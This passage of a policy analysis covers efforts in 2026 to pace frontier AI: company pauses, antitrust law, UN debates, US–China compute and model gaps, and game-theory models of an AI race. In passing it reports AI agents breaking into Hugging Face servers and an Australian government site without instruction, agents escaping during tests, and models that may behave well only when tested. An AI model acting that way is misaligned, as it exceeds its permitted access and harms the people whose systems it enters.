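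Robert O'Callahan, a programmer who signed the July letter, rejects this kind of suspicion in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), saying that every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about them, but sincere people can still propose rules that protect their employers.

The effect depends on how a government writes the rule. Anthropic's June proposal would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Small start-ups would be exempt, which weakens the American Conservative's main complaint. A limit on speed is more troubling than a testing requirement because it would tend to preserve the ranking of developers at the time it began, and Anthropic was at or near the top.

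The concern about evaluators is also reasonable, whatever one thinks of Amodei's motives. An auditor paid by a company, or funded by people close to it, has a reason to be lenient. A government could choose and pay the evaluators itself, though it would need to find people with the right skills.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and to letting Amodei in particular hold so much power over the outcome. Other critics fear AI more than Amodei does. One of them, thezvi, writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate" and that the company is itself racing to build superintelligence.

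### Why separate pauses did not add up to a slowdown

Several companies slowed parts of their work in 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. It also paused work on its next major model, Astra, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. In November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend).

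The US government caused other delays. Fortune reported that, before the July letter, Anthropic had suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. These measures limited who could use finished models but did not stop companies from training new ones.

Each company decided for itself when to pause, which work to stop and when to resume, and its competitors had promised nothing in return, so this was not a coordinated slowdown. Six weeks is also only about a ninth of the shorter period Amodei hopes to gain.

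Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race. But if the others slow down, a company that keeps going can take their customers, and if the others race, a company that slows down falls behind. Each company does better by continuing whatever the others do, so they all continue. Embedded evaluators would let companies see whether their rivals were keeping a promise to slow down, but the companies would still have to make that promise first.

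AI developers who promise each other to slow down take a legal risk. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and serious violations can lead to fines and prison sentences. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a deal to restrict output or slow innovation. Anthropic may delay a model by six weeks on its own, but if it and OpenAI agreed to both wait six weeks, they might be breaking the law, even if safety was their only motive.

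Existing antitrust exemptions cover only part of what Amodei has in mind. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to competitors that do research together, but it is poorly suited to a pacing agreement, under which they would do less research or delay it. Amodei has therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits. Even with a waiver, directors would have to consider their duties to shareholders, and private plaintiffs might still sue.

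Antitrust law is probably a smaller obstacle than competition between the companies. It doesn't stop a company from slowing down alone, or from following a rival's public example without any agreement. A waiver would make an agreement to slow down legal, but a company that expected to win the race could still refuse to sign.

Amodei says the most effective method would be regulation covering every American frontier company, including those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Companies obeying a law don't need an agreement with each other, and none can gain by staying out. His November essay outlines a law that would require companies to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. It would also mandate testing and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit meant to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. But an American law would not bind developers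 in China.

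## The General Assembly and Security Council debates of September 2026

Ten days after Amodei published his plan, most of the world's leaders met in New York. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres gave the leaders a list of requests, and the Security Council heard from Amodei and Altman in person. The debates showed which kinds of cooperation governments might accept, and that the United States was not the only obstacle to other kinds.

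### What Guterres proposed

Guterres made five main requests at his press conference on 16 September and in his last address to the General Assembly on 22 September.

| Request | Who would act | Would it bind them? | What he left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share information on new safety risks | The countries leading AI development | He proposed no legal duty | Which events count, how quickly to report them, and to whom |
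| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | The countries leading AI development | He proposed no legal duty | Which models to test, who runs the tests, and what follows a bad result |
| Create the conditions for "responsible pacing" | All governments | Unspecified | How slow, for how long, and what would trigger it |
| Build a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight | All governments | Unspecified | Who the overseers would be and what powers they would have |
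| Hold an international summit | Governments, companies, scientists and civil society | Summit declarations usually don't | The date, the host and the agenda |

Guterres wanted the countries with the most advanced AI to make contact first, exchange information and agree on some common guardrails. According to Business Standard, he said that a race to the bottom could otherwise one day lead to "a gigantic disaster at global level". He did not ask all 193 member states to write the rules together, so he seems to accept much of the claim that limits on AI depend on Washington and Beijing.

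The value of sharing information, which looks like the easiest request to meet, depends on who receives it. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A warning channel between the United States and China would not necessarily have helped Australia. Countries that build no frontier models can still be harmed by them, so they have a reason to want a warning system that includes more countries.

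Allies already test models jointly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading companies, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Rivals would find this harder, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing what a dangerous answer looks like, and neither government would want to share that knowledge with the other. In July, Guterres had made a less demanding proposal, that governments adopt common approaches to testing and risk management based on international law (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). Each country could then run the same tests at home and compare results, although each would have to trust the other's.

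Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", according to Slodkowski, but did not ask them to begin slowing down. In their July letter, AI company employees similarly wanted the tools for a slowdown to be ready in case anyone needed them. At his press conference, Guterres also spoke of identifying when more powerful systems may need stronger safeguards, which implies some kind of threshold, but he gave no number or test for it.

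The proposed framework for managing risks is harder to assess. Such a framework is usually a procedure for identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how bad it would be, and reducing the danger. The US government published a voluntary one for AI in 2023. Independent oversight would be more ambitious, because no UN body can currently inspect an AI developer. International inspectors would normally need a state's consent to enter its companies' offices, and Guterres did not explain why the United States or China would give it.

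Reporters asked him why the leaders' meeting the following week could not serve as a summit on AI. He replied that there was no time to prepare properly, but that a serious one would make sense "at the right moment". He called it essential to have everybody on board, including companies and scientists.

### Why he thinks separate pauses will fail

Guterres's strongest argument was that voluntary pauses, which some companies had already begun, would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua). He did not spell out his reasoning.

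If one company pauses alone, its rivals can build the same dangerous system a few months later, so the world gains little time. If nobody can verify the pause, competitors may suspect that the company is still training models in secret, which gives them a reason to keep going even if they would prefer that everyone stop. If companies pause different activities, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, work can continue wherever the restrictions are weakest.

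This argument is convincing when applied to slowing the whole field, but less so against a pause meant to fix a particular fault. When OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, that model became less dangerous regardless of what other companies did.

Guterres concluded that if development ought to slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". He did not claim that the risks had reached that point, and no UN body is responsible for deciding when they have, since the Scientific Panel may summarise evidence but cannot prescribe policy. A government could accept everything he said about pauses and still argue that it was too early for one.

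### Trump's case against international control

Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme", telling the Assembly that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He said that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, that he would not stifle its growth, and that his government would watch it closely through the Department of Justice. A week earlier he had called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX".

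His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made a more careful case in the Security Council the next day. He said the government's main responsibility was to make sure AI benefited American citizens and protected their liberty. He said rapid progress was no reason to pause development or "constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also argued that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, so the UN should help countries share good practices and build their own expertise.

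Trump's concern about losing the lead is a reasonable objection to a limit on development that nobody can check. If American companies obeyed the limit and Chinese companies secretly did not, the United States would fall behind. The concern is a much weaker objection to sharing information, which slows nobody down. Similarly, the promise of economic growth is a stronger reason not to slow development than to refuse safety tests.

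Kratsios inferred from governments' limited understanding of AI that they should not regulate it globally yet. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, drew the opposite conclusion from the same problem. He told the meeting that AI's abilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Kratsios is probably right that detailed worldwide rules written in 2026 would soon be out of date. But governments could require companies to report incidents without understanding exactly why models misbehave, and the reports would help them find out.

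It is also unclear what Trump's alternative would involve. The Department of Justice mainly enforces existing law, often after someone has broken it. The threat of prosecution could deter reckless companies, but prosecution would come too late if a model had already caused a catastrophe.

### What other leaders wanted

Several other presidents wanted more control over AI but disagreed about the main danger. French President Emmanuel Macron worried about depending on foreign companies. He said that every region should have its own computing power, language models and AI industry. He also told the Assembly that governments should be able to audit AI models themselves instead of relying on a few private companies, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He called for more international cooperation in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity,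 defence and space.

Macron also acknowledged that a global race to build frontier models was under way and said that France meant to take part. This is in tension with what Barrot told the Council a day later, though the two positions are compatible if France wants common rules for a race it intends to join, much as Amodei wants both to slow down and to stay ahead. But Macron's plan would make an agreement harder to reach in one respect, because a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover a smaller share of frontier models if every region built them.

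Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an unforgivable historical omission. Brazil can do some of this itself by setting conditions for services that companies sell to Brazilians. It has far less influence over how a company in California trains a model, or over an agent that escapes during a test.

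Lee Jae Myung, the president of South Korea, was more concerned about inequality. He thought AI could drive prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it". South Korea would therefore set up a global AI hub for international organisations, development banks, companies and researchers. The hub would apply AI to problems such as climate change, health and food security, but would not limit the technology. South Korea could still influence limits on AI, since its companies make most of the high-speed memory used in advanced AI chips.

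African governments had raised inequality at a Security Council debate a year earlier, in September 2025. Somalia's president, Hassan Sheikh Mohamud, warned of "digital colonialism". Algeria's foreign minister, Ahmed Attaf, said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary technology rules, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*. This is a practical problem with leaving AI to national governments, as Kratsios proposed, because many would have to build the laws and expertise almost from nothing. At the same debate, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, wanted the Council to promote safeguards that keep humans in control of military AI.

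Guterres had tried to respond to these concerns before the September meetings. In July he said that more than 20 countries, including China, had nominated centres for a network to help poorer countries develop AI skills, and he promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. In a speech that month, published by the United Nations, he argued that AI could become "the great equalizer of the twenty-first century" if it was used well and shared widely. He saw no conflict between sharing AI widely and strengthening safeguards. Still, a government that has barely begun to use AI may well care more about getting access to it than about slowing it down.

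### The Security Council hears from the companies

France held the Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. According to the Center on International Cooperation, this was the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control.

France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The argument matters legally because the Council could not order sanctions or similar measures over an ordinary economic question. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Amodei agreed with France, telling members that the risks were serious enough for the Council and should not be left to economy and telecommunications ministries.

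Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that those systems can be aligned, monitored and kept safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). The UN's own Panel had found no reliable way to tell whether a model behaves well only during tests. If strong evidence requires such a method, companies would have to stop building more capable models until somebody invents one. Altman presumably meant something weaker, but he did not define "strong".

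His requests to governments were more modest. He wanted common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. He also asked for a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators to warn each other of new threats. He said OpenAI had already slowed development on its own because of safety concerns.

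Altman was also worried about concentrated power, and said that no person, company or country should be able to use the best models to impose its worldview on everyone else. He added that anyone who claims to be the only trustworthy guardian of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). This is a problem for anyone who wants one country to stay ahead for the sake of safety, because other countries have to trust that country's intentions.

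Amodei called AI "the most important global security issue facing the world today". He thought it might take only a year or two, perhaps less, to build what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning huge numbers of AI systems as capable as the best human experts. He said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, but that the risks were too big for one company to manage.

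He proposed three areas of cooperation. The first was narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The second was evaluation and verification, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. The third was common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents.

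None of Amodei's three requests would directly slow AI development, the main subject of his essay. He may have chosen requests that the governments in the room were more likely to accept. The ban on using AI to make biological weapons would also add less than it seems to, because this is already illegal almost everywhere. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop these weapons, and Resolution 1540 requires every state to outlaw their development by terrorists. The useful addition would be to require developers to make sure their models don't help anyone make biological weapons.

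Verification would matter more for a slowdown. If states could assess each other's frontier models and check promises about them, they would meet part of what Guterres called the conditions for pacing.

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, Bengio went further than either executive. He called for the licensing of frontier AI, which would require developers to get official permission for some stage of their work. This would restrict companies more than any other measure put to the Council that day, since a regulator could refuse permission. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, two governments could both promise to report every incident and still disagree about whether one had happened.

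Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for more openness and suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did, after a security incident or when the traces might help others defend themselves. Outsiders could then check a company's version of events, which they could do only partly after the July attack. But a full trace may also contain a working method for breaking into computers, so someone would have to decide who may read it.

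Delangue also gave the Council a reason to be careful with guardrails. Hugging Face had used a Chinese AI model to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American ones. Safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers can also prevent it from helping the people they attack. He said the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI", for example between attackers and defenders or between a few countries and the rest, and he recommended open-source models to reduce it. Open-source models would make a slowdown harder to enforce, because nobody can recall a model once its parameters are public.

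All four outside speakers came from North American institutions or companies. Western developers told the Council they might accept common standards, but nobody spoke for a Chinese developer, so the Council did not learn whether their Chinese rivals would accept them too.

### How the members answered

Russia, like the United States, insisted on national control. Its deputy ambassador agreed that humans must stay in control of AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that any international dialogue should be inclusive, take place between governments and proceed by consensus. Consensus would let any participant block a decision, as Russia and others did in the talks on autonomous weapons two months later. Russia's insistence on talks between governments fits poorly with the summit Guterres wants, where companies and scientists would take part.

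Russia could veto a Security Council resolution limiting AI even if the United States and China both supported it, so the outcome does not depend on those two alone. Russia might not use its veto against two more powerful members, but it could at least ask for something in return for letting the resolution pass.

Britain and France wanted more. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave the protection of their citizens to private companies. He wanted frontier models rigorously tested, governments able to see what AI companies are doing, and stronger defences in case a model is misused anyway. He noted that the leading companies had already offered to open themselves to scrutiny, and he urged governments to accept. Barrot urged countries to write rules together within the UN. He compared the moment with the start of the atomic age, when governments also had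 to work out how to benefit from a technology while avoiding its worst consequences.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised unnamed major powers for trying to preserve their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony". He objected to countries "banding together into a petty us-versus-them clique". He said this held back smaller countries and could split the world into incompatible technical standards, with consequences for global security. He supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and told technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. In his reported remarks, Fu did not call for a slowdown.

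The meeting was a briefing, and press accounts mention no resolution or joint statement. Most of the concrete suggestions came from the invited speakers, who had no vote. Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Delangue all asked for better reporting of incidents. American and Chinese officials were also closest to a deal on incident reporting, and their presidents announced one two days later.

### What had changed since 2023

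The Council first met on AI on 18 July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT's release. Britain held the presidency, and its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the meeting. The speakers were Guterres, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to China Daily (2023). The discussion broadly covered AI's opportunities and risks for peace. Guterres warned that terrorists and others with malicious aims could use AI, and welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI.

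By 2026 the discussion had become much more concrete. The head of one company described to the Council how another company's AI system had broken into its servers without being instructed to, a danger that had been hypothetical in 2023. The warnings had also become harder to dismiss as the fears of outsiders, because they came from the people in charge of the most advanced models.

The American position also changed. In 2023 the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. In December 2024 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, chaired a Council meeting on AI. South Korea arranged another for September 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The United States had helped to put AI on the Council's agenda before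 Kratsios warned that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The change of president altered the American position more than any change in the technology did, and another president could alter it again.

China has been more consistent. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and supported a central role for the UN in coordinating guiding principles, according to the South China Morning Post's *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*.

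### China's proposals for the UN and beyond

Zhang also presented five principles at that meeting, covering ethics, safety and human control, fairness, openness and peaceful use. Xi Jinping included similar ideas in a Global AI Governance Initiative three months later. In it, China supports testing AI systems according to how risky they are and discussing an international AI institution within the UN. China also opposes exclusive groups of countries and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development.

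China repeatedly opposes such measures in its statements. In December 2024 Fu told the Council that China "firmly opposes discriminatory barriers" and that a few countries should not decide how the world governs AI (Zhang 2024, *China's envoy*). He probably had American export controls mainly in mind. China's calls for global cooperation on AI are partly a request for the United States to sell it chips, which Washington's offers to share good practices do not include.

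China backed the UN's new bodies when they were created, and its vice foreign minister called them "a significant step forward in global AI governance" (Ma (2025), in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). It has also been building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025 with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China said then that the organisation would help countries coordinate their AI policies and technical standards, and give developing countries more access to the technology. Xi opened the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Fudan University (2026), which suggests that AI diplomacy has become a priority for him.

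China risks little by supporting the UN, because the General Assembly cannot bind it and it has a veto in the Security Council. It also gains allies by complaining that rich countries dominate AI, a complaint many developing countries share. Its concern about safety may still be sincere. Beijing already regulates algorithms and training data at home and requires companies to label AI-generated content, which is more than Trump has wanted to do. But those rules mostly concern what AI produces and how companies use it, and they don't limit how capable a model may become.

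China's UN proposals have a similar gap. In them, China asks that AI remain safe and under human control, and its diplomats say that development and security deserve equal weight. A government could use that principle to justify a slowdown if it decided that security had fallen behind, but China has mostly used it to argue that safety must not become an excuse for holding other countries back. It would be difficult to move from that argument to a limit on the speed of AI development, particularly one that kept the United States ahead.

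### Guterres's last appeal

Guterres returned to the Security Council on 24 November for a debate on conflict and technological change, where he was somewhat more specific than in September. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wanted countries to work towards these through the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, and he repeated his call for a risk management framework with credible and independent oversight.

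He also put more emphasis on the companies. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that the same standard should apply to AI. Aviation shows that strict safety rules need not destroy an industry. Aircraft makers have to prove that a new design is safe before it carries passengers, and people fly more than ever. But regulators don't yet know how to test whether an AI agent will follow its instructions, so an approval process for frontier models would begin with much weaker evidence than one for aircraft.

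Guterres urged governments to start negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons at once, three days after the Geneva conference had failed to agree on negotiations. He called connecting AI to the systems that control nuclear weapons "a recipe for catastrophe" and said that only humans should decide whether to use those weapons.

His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will almost certainly be the one to organise any summit of the kind he described. Another opportunity may come in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. Miliband told the Council that Britain would use the year to work towards a single set of global principles and standards for AI. G20 declarations depend on consensus and have no legal force, but the group is small enough to negotiate in detail and includes several countries,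 such as France and South Korea, that want a larger role in AI.

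## Why a limit on AI is thought to need both the United States and China

The argument that a limit on AI needs both the United States and China has three premises: companies in the two countries do almost all frontier development, neither government will hold its companies back if the other country might overtake it, and nobody else can force either government to do so. If all three are true, a limit that only one country accepts will leave the other free to build the same models, and will probably collapse once the other starts to catch up.

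People rarely defend the whole argument at once, but parts of it are common. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that experts think the future of AI will depend significantly on what the two countries do and don't do. Others are more outspoken about the fear of being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing down through excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank,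 has written that a ban adopted by one country alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

The claim that nobody can compel the United States or China rests partly on law, since both can veto a Security Council resolution, and partly on their power. It is the weakest of the three claims, because a few smaller countries control things that both need.

### Who has the computing power

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Its figure for China includes chips made there. The UN panel's higher figure for China covered only the largest clusters of chips.

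Both figures may miss some of the computing power Chinese developers use. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because so little is public. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China chips with the processing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries, and a count by location includes those chips in the host country's total.

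These corrections would not close the gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if China's 10% share excluded every chip in the highest smuggling estimate, adding them would raise that share to only about a fifth.

Compute figures don't separate the chips that train new models from the many that run finished ones for customers. The writer Dror Poleg has added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database, and the United States and China account for nearly all of it. His chart omits models the database doesn't list, but a secret frontier project in a third country would need a very large data centre, which is hard to hide.

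### How far behind China is

The United States leads by less in models than in compute, though how much less depends on the test. In late November, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% lower. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a much smaller gap in September on another benchmark, LiveBench, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. The first index had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse, and neither score measures how dangerous a model is.

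Measuring the gap in months is more useful for judging how long a country could safely wait. According to Tom's Hardware, Epoch AI estimates that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk used the same figure for Chinese developers in general. Tom's Hardware adds that the gap could grow to nine months as Washington restricts chip rentals and American companies make their models harder to copy.

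Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open models trail the leading ones at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as American models from four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Both of the open models in the published comparison were Chinese, so the result is a fair guide to China's position in hacking, but it doesn't cover other abilities or Chinese models that remain private.

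If a Chinese model matches the best American model of six months ago, China won't necessarily match today's best model in six months. AISI makes this point about two American models from April, which were far better at hacking than any earlier model. British and American government testers later found that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

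Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times. It can change quickly, as when Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July to ninth by mid-September. The claim that AI development is concentrated in the two countries holds up well for now, since they have more than 80% of the compute, nearly all the measured frontier training and the best models.

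### When holding back pays

Whether the fear of being overtaken rules out an agreement depends on what a country would gain by racing while its rival held back. In a simple game that illustrates this, two countries each choose to hold back or race without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets 4 points. If both race, each gets 1. A country that holds back alone gets 0. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

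Suppose that racing against a restrained rival pays 3, and let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The expected payoffs are:

holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

racing: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1

Holding back is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2*p* + 1, which means *p* is at least 50%. A country should therefore race only if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to hold back.

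Now suppose that racing alone has a payoff of 5. The expected payoff from racing becomes 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 4*p* + 1, which is always one point more than the 4*p* from holding back. Trust no longer helps, because even a country that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

| Chance that the rival holds back | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from racing, if racing alone pays 3 | Payoff from racing, if racing alone pays 5 |
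|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 2.8 | 4.6 |

If racing alone earns a country 5 points, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Axios saw among AI companies. If it earns 3, the game is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt, in which both countries want to hold back as long as the other does. Enforcement can turn the first game into the second. If a country caught racing alone could expect a 2-point penalty, its payoff would fall from 5 to 3, which is one reason checking matters so much.

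### Which game is the real one

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and rather pessimistic model of several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the safety level the team chose.

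When the teams know each other's skill, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead allows:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. At full enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls by half, the chance drops to 40%. In the model, a narrow gap between hostile rivals is therefore dangerous, and the 2026 figures show roughly that situation. But at full enmity a disaster counts as no worse than losing, which is an odd assumption if the disaster might kill everyone.

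Katzke and Futerman drop that assumption and argue that the race is a trust dilemma. They start from the belief of racing's supporters that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, a country about to lose the race would have a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people commanding it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

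All this makes racing alone much less attractive. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works well against people like Aschenbrenner because it uses premises they already accept. It is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to bring steady economic and military gains rather than sudden dominance, since that government would see less danger in racing. Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, and they are optimistic only about arms control for superintelligence.

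Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, show more exactly where one game becomes the other. Suppose the winner gets A and the loser gets B, while any acceleration costs both countries c in added risk. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still wins with probability x, which is less than half. The race is a prisoner's dilemma when:

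(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2 and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, the left side equals 2. The countries are stuck racing if they put the added risk below 2, and can cooperate if they put it higher. Giving the loser a larger share of the benefits would also weaken the reason to race, because it raises B.

The RAND researchers also consider a case in which the countries choose repeatedly until one succeeds. Cooperation is then easier if success is far off, because each side has time to punish cheating. If Amodei is right that extremely powerful systems are only a year or two away, the two governments can't rely much on having that time.

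How large the danger has to be is the subject of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If a rival holds back, building superintelligence alone is a gamble between victory and catastrophe. Holding back is better when the probability of catastrophe is greater than:

value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of catastrophe)

For an agreement to be stable, the probability of catastrophe must exceed 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, but 10% is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad. Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more, so by their estimates an agreement could be stable.

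An agreement would need the support of both presidents, and Trump has called the threat of AI destroying humanity a hoax. A leader who thinks the danger is near zero faces a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true risk. One such leader is enough to spoil an agreement, because the other can't safely hold back alone. The published models therefore show neither that a deal is impossible nor that one is available now. The leaders' incentives can change if both come to see the danger as serious.

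### Could the leader slow down alone?

The most direct challenge to the argument is that the United States could slow down without China and still stay ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give this challenge some mathematical support in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which contains the model behind the earlier case of a leader pausing while a laggard sprints. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

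Their formulas can be applied to a winner-take-all contest in which there is little doubt about what building superintelligence requires. Two equal rivals would both keep to a pause if each thought catastrophe was at least 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. For one to pause while the other raced, it would have to think catastrophe was about nine times as bad. But a country with a 90% chance of winning would pause even against a racing rival once it thought catastrophe was about as bad as victory was good. The country behind would keep racing until it thought catastrophe was 3.7 times as bad.

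The paper has not been peer reviewed, and some of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. It also optimistically assumes that a pause removes all the danger. Still, it shows why a leader in AI might rationally pause first. In practice, the size of the lead limits this option, as it does Amodei's plan. China has come within six or seven months of the United States with about a seventh of the compute, so a large lead in chips doesn't produce an equally large lead in time.

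### The leverage of countries that make chips

A focus on the United States and China understates the influence of countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. World AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, so about 70% of it is less than a year old at the end of a typical year. If TSMC stopped deliveries, existing data centres would keep running, but after a year the world would have less than a third of the compute it would otherwise have had.

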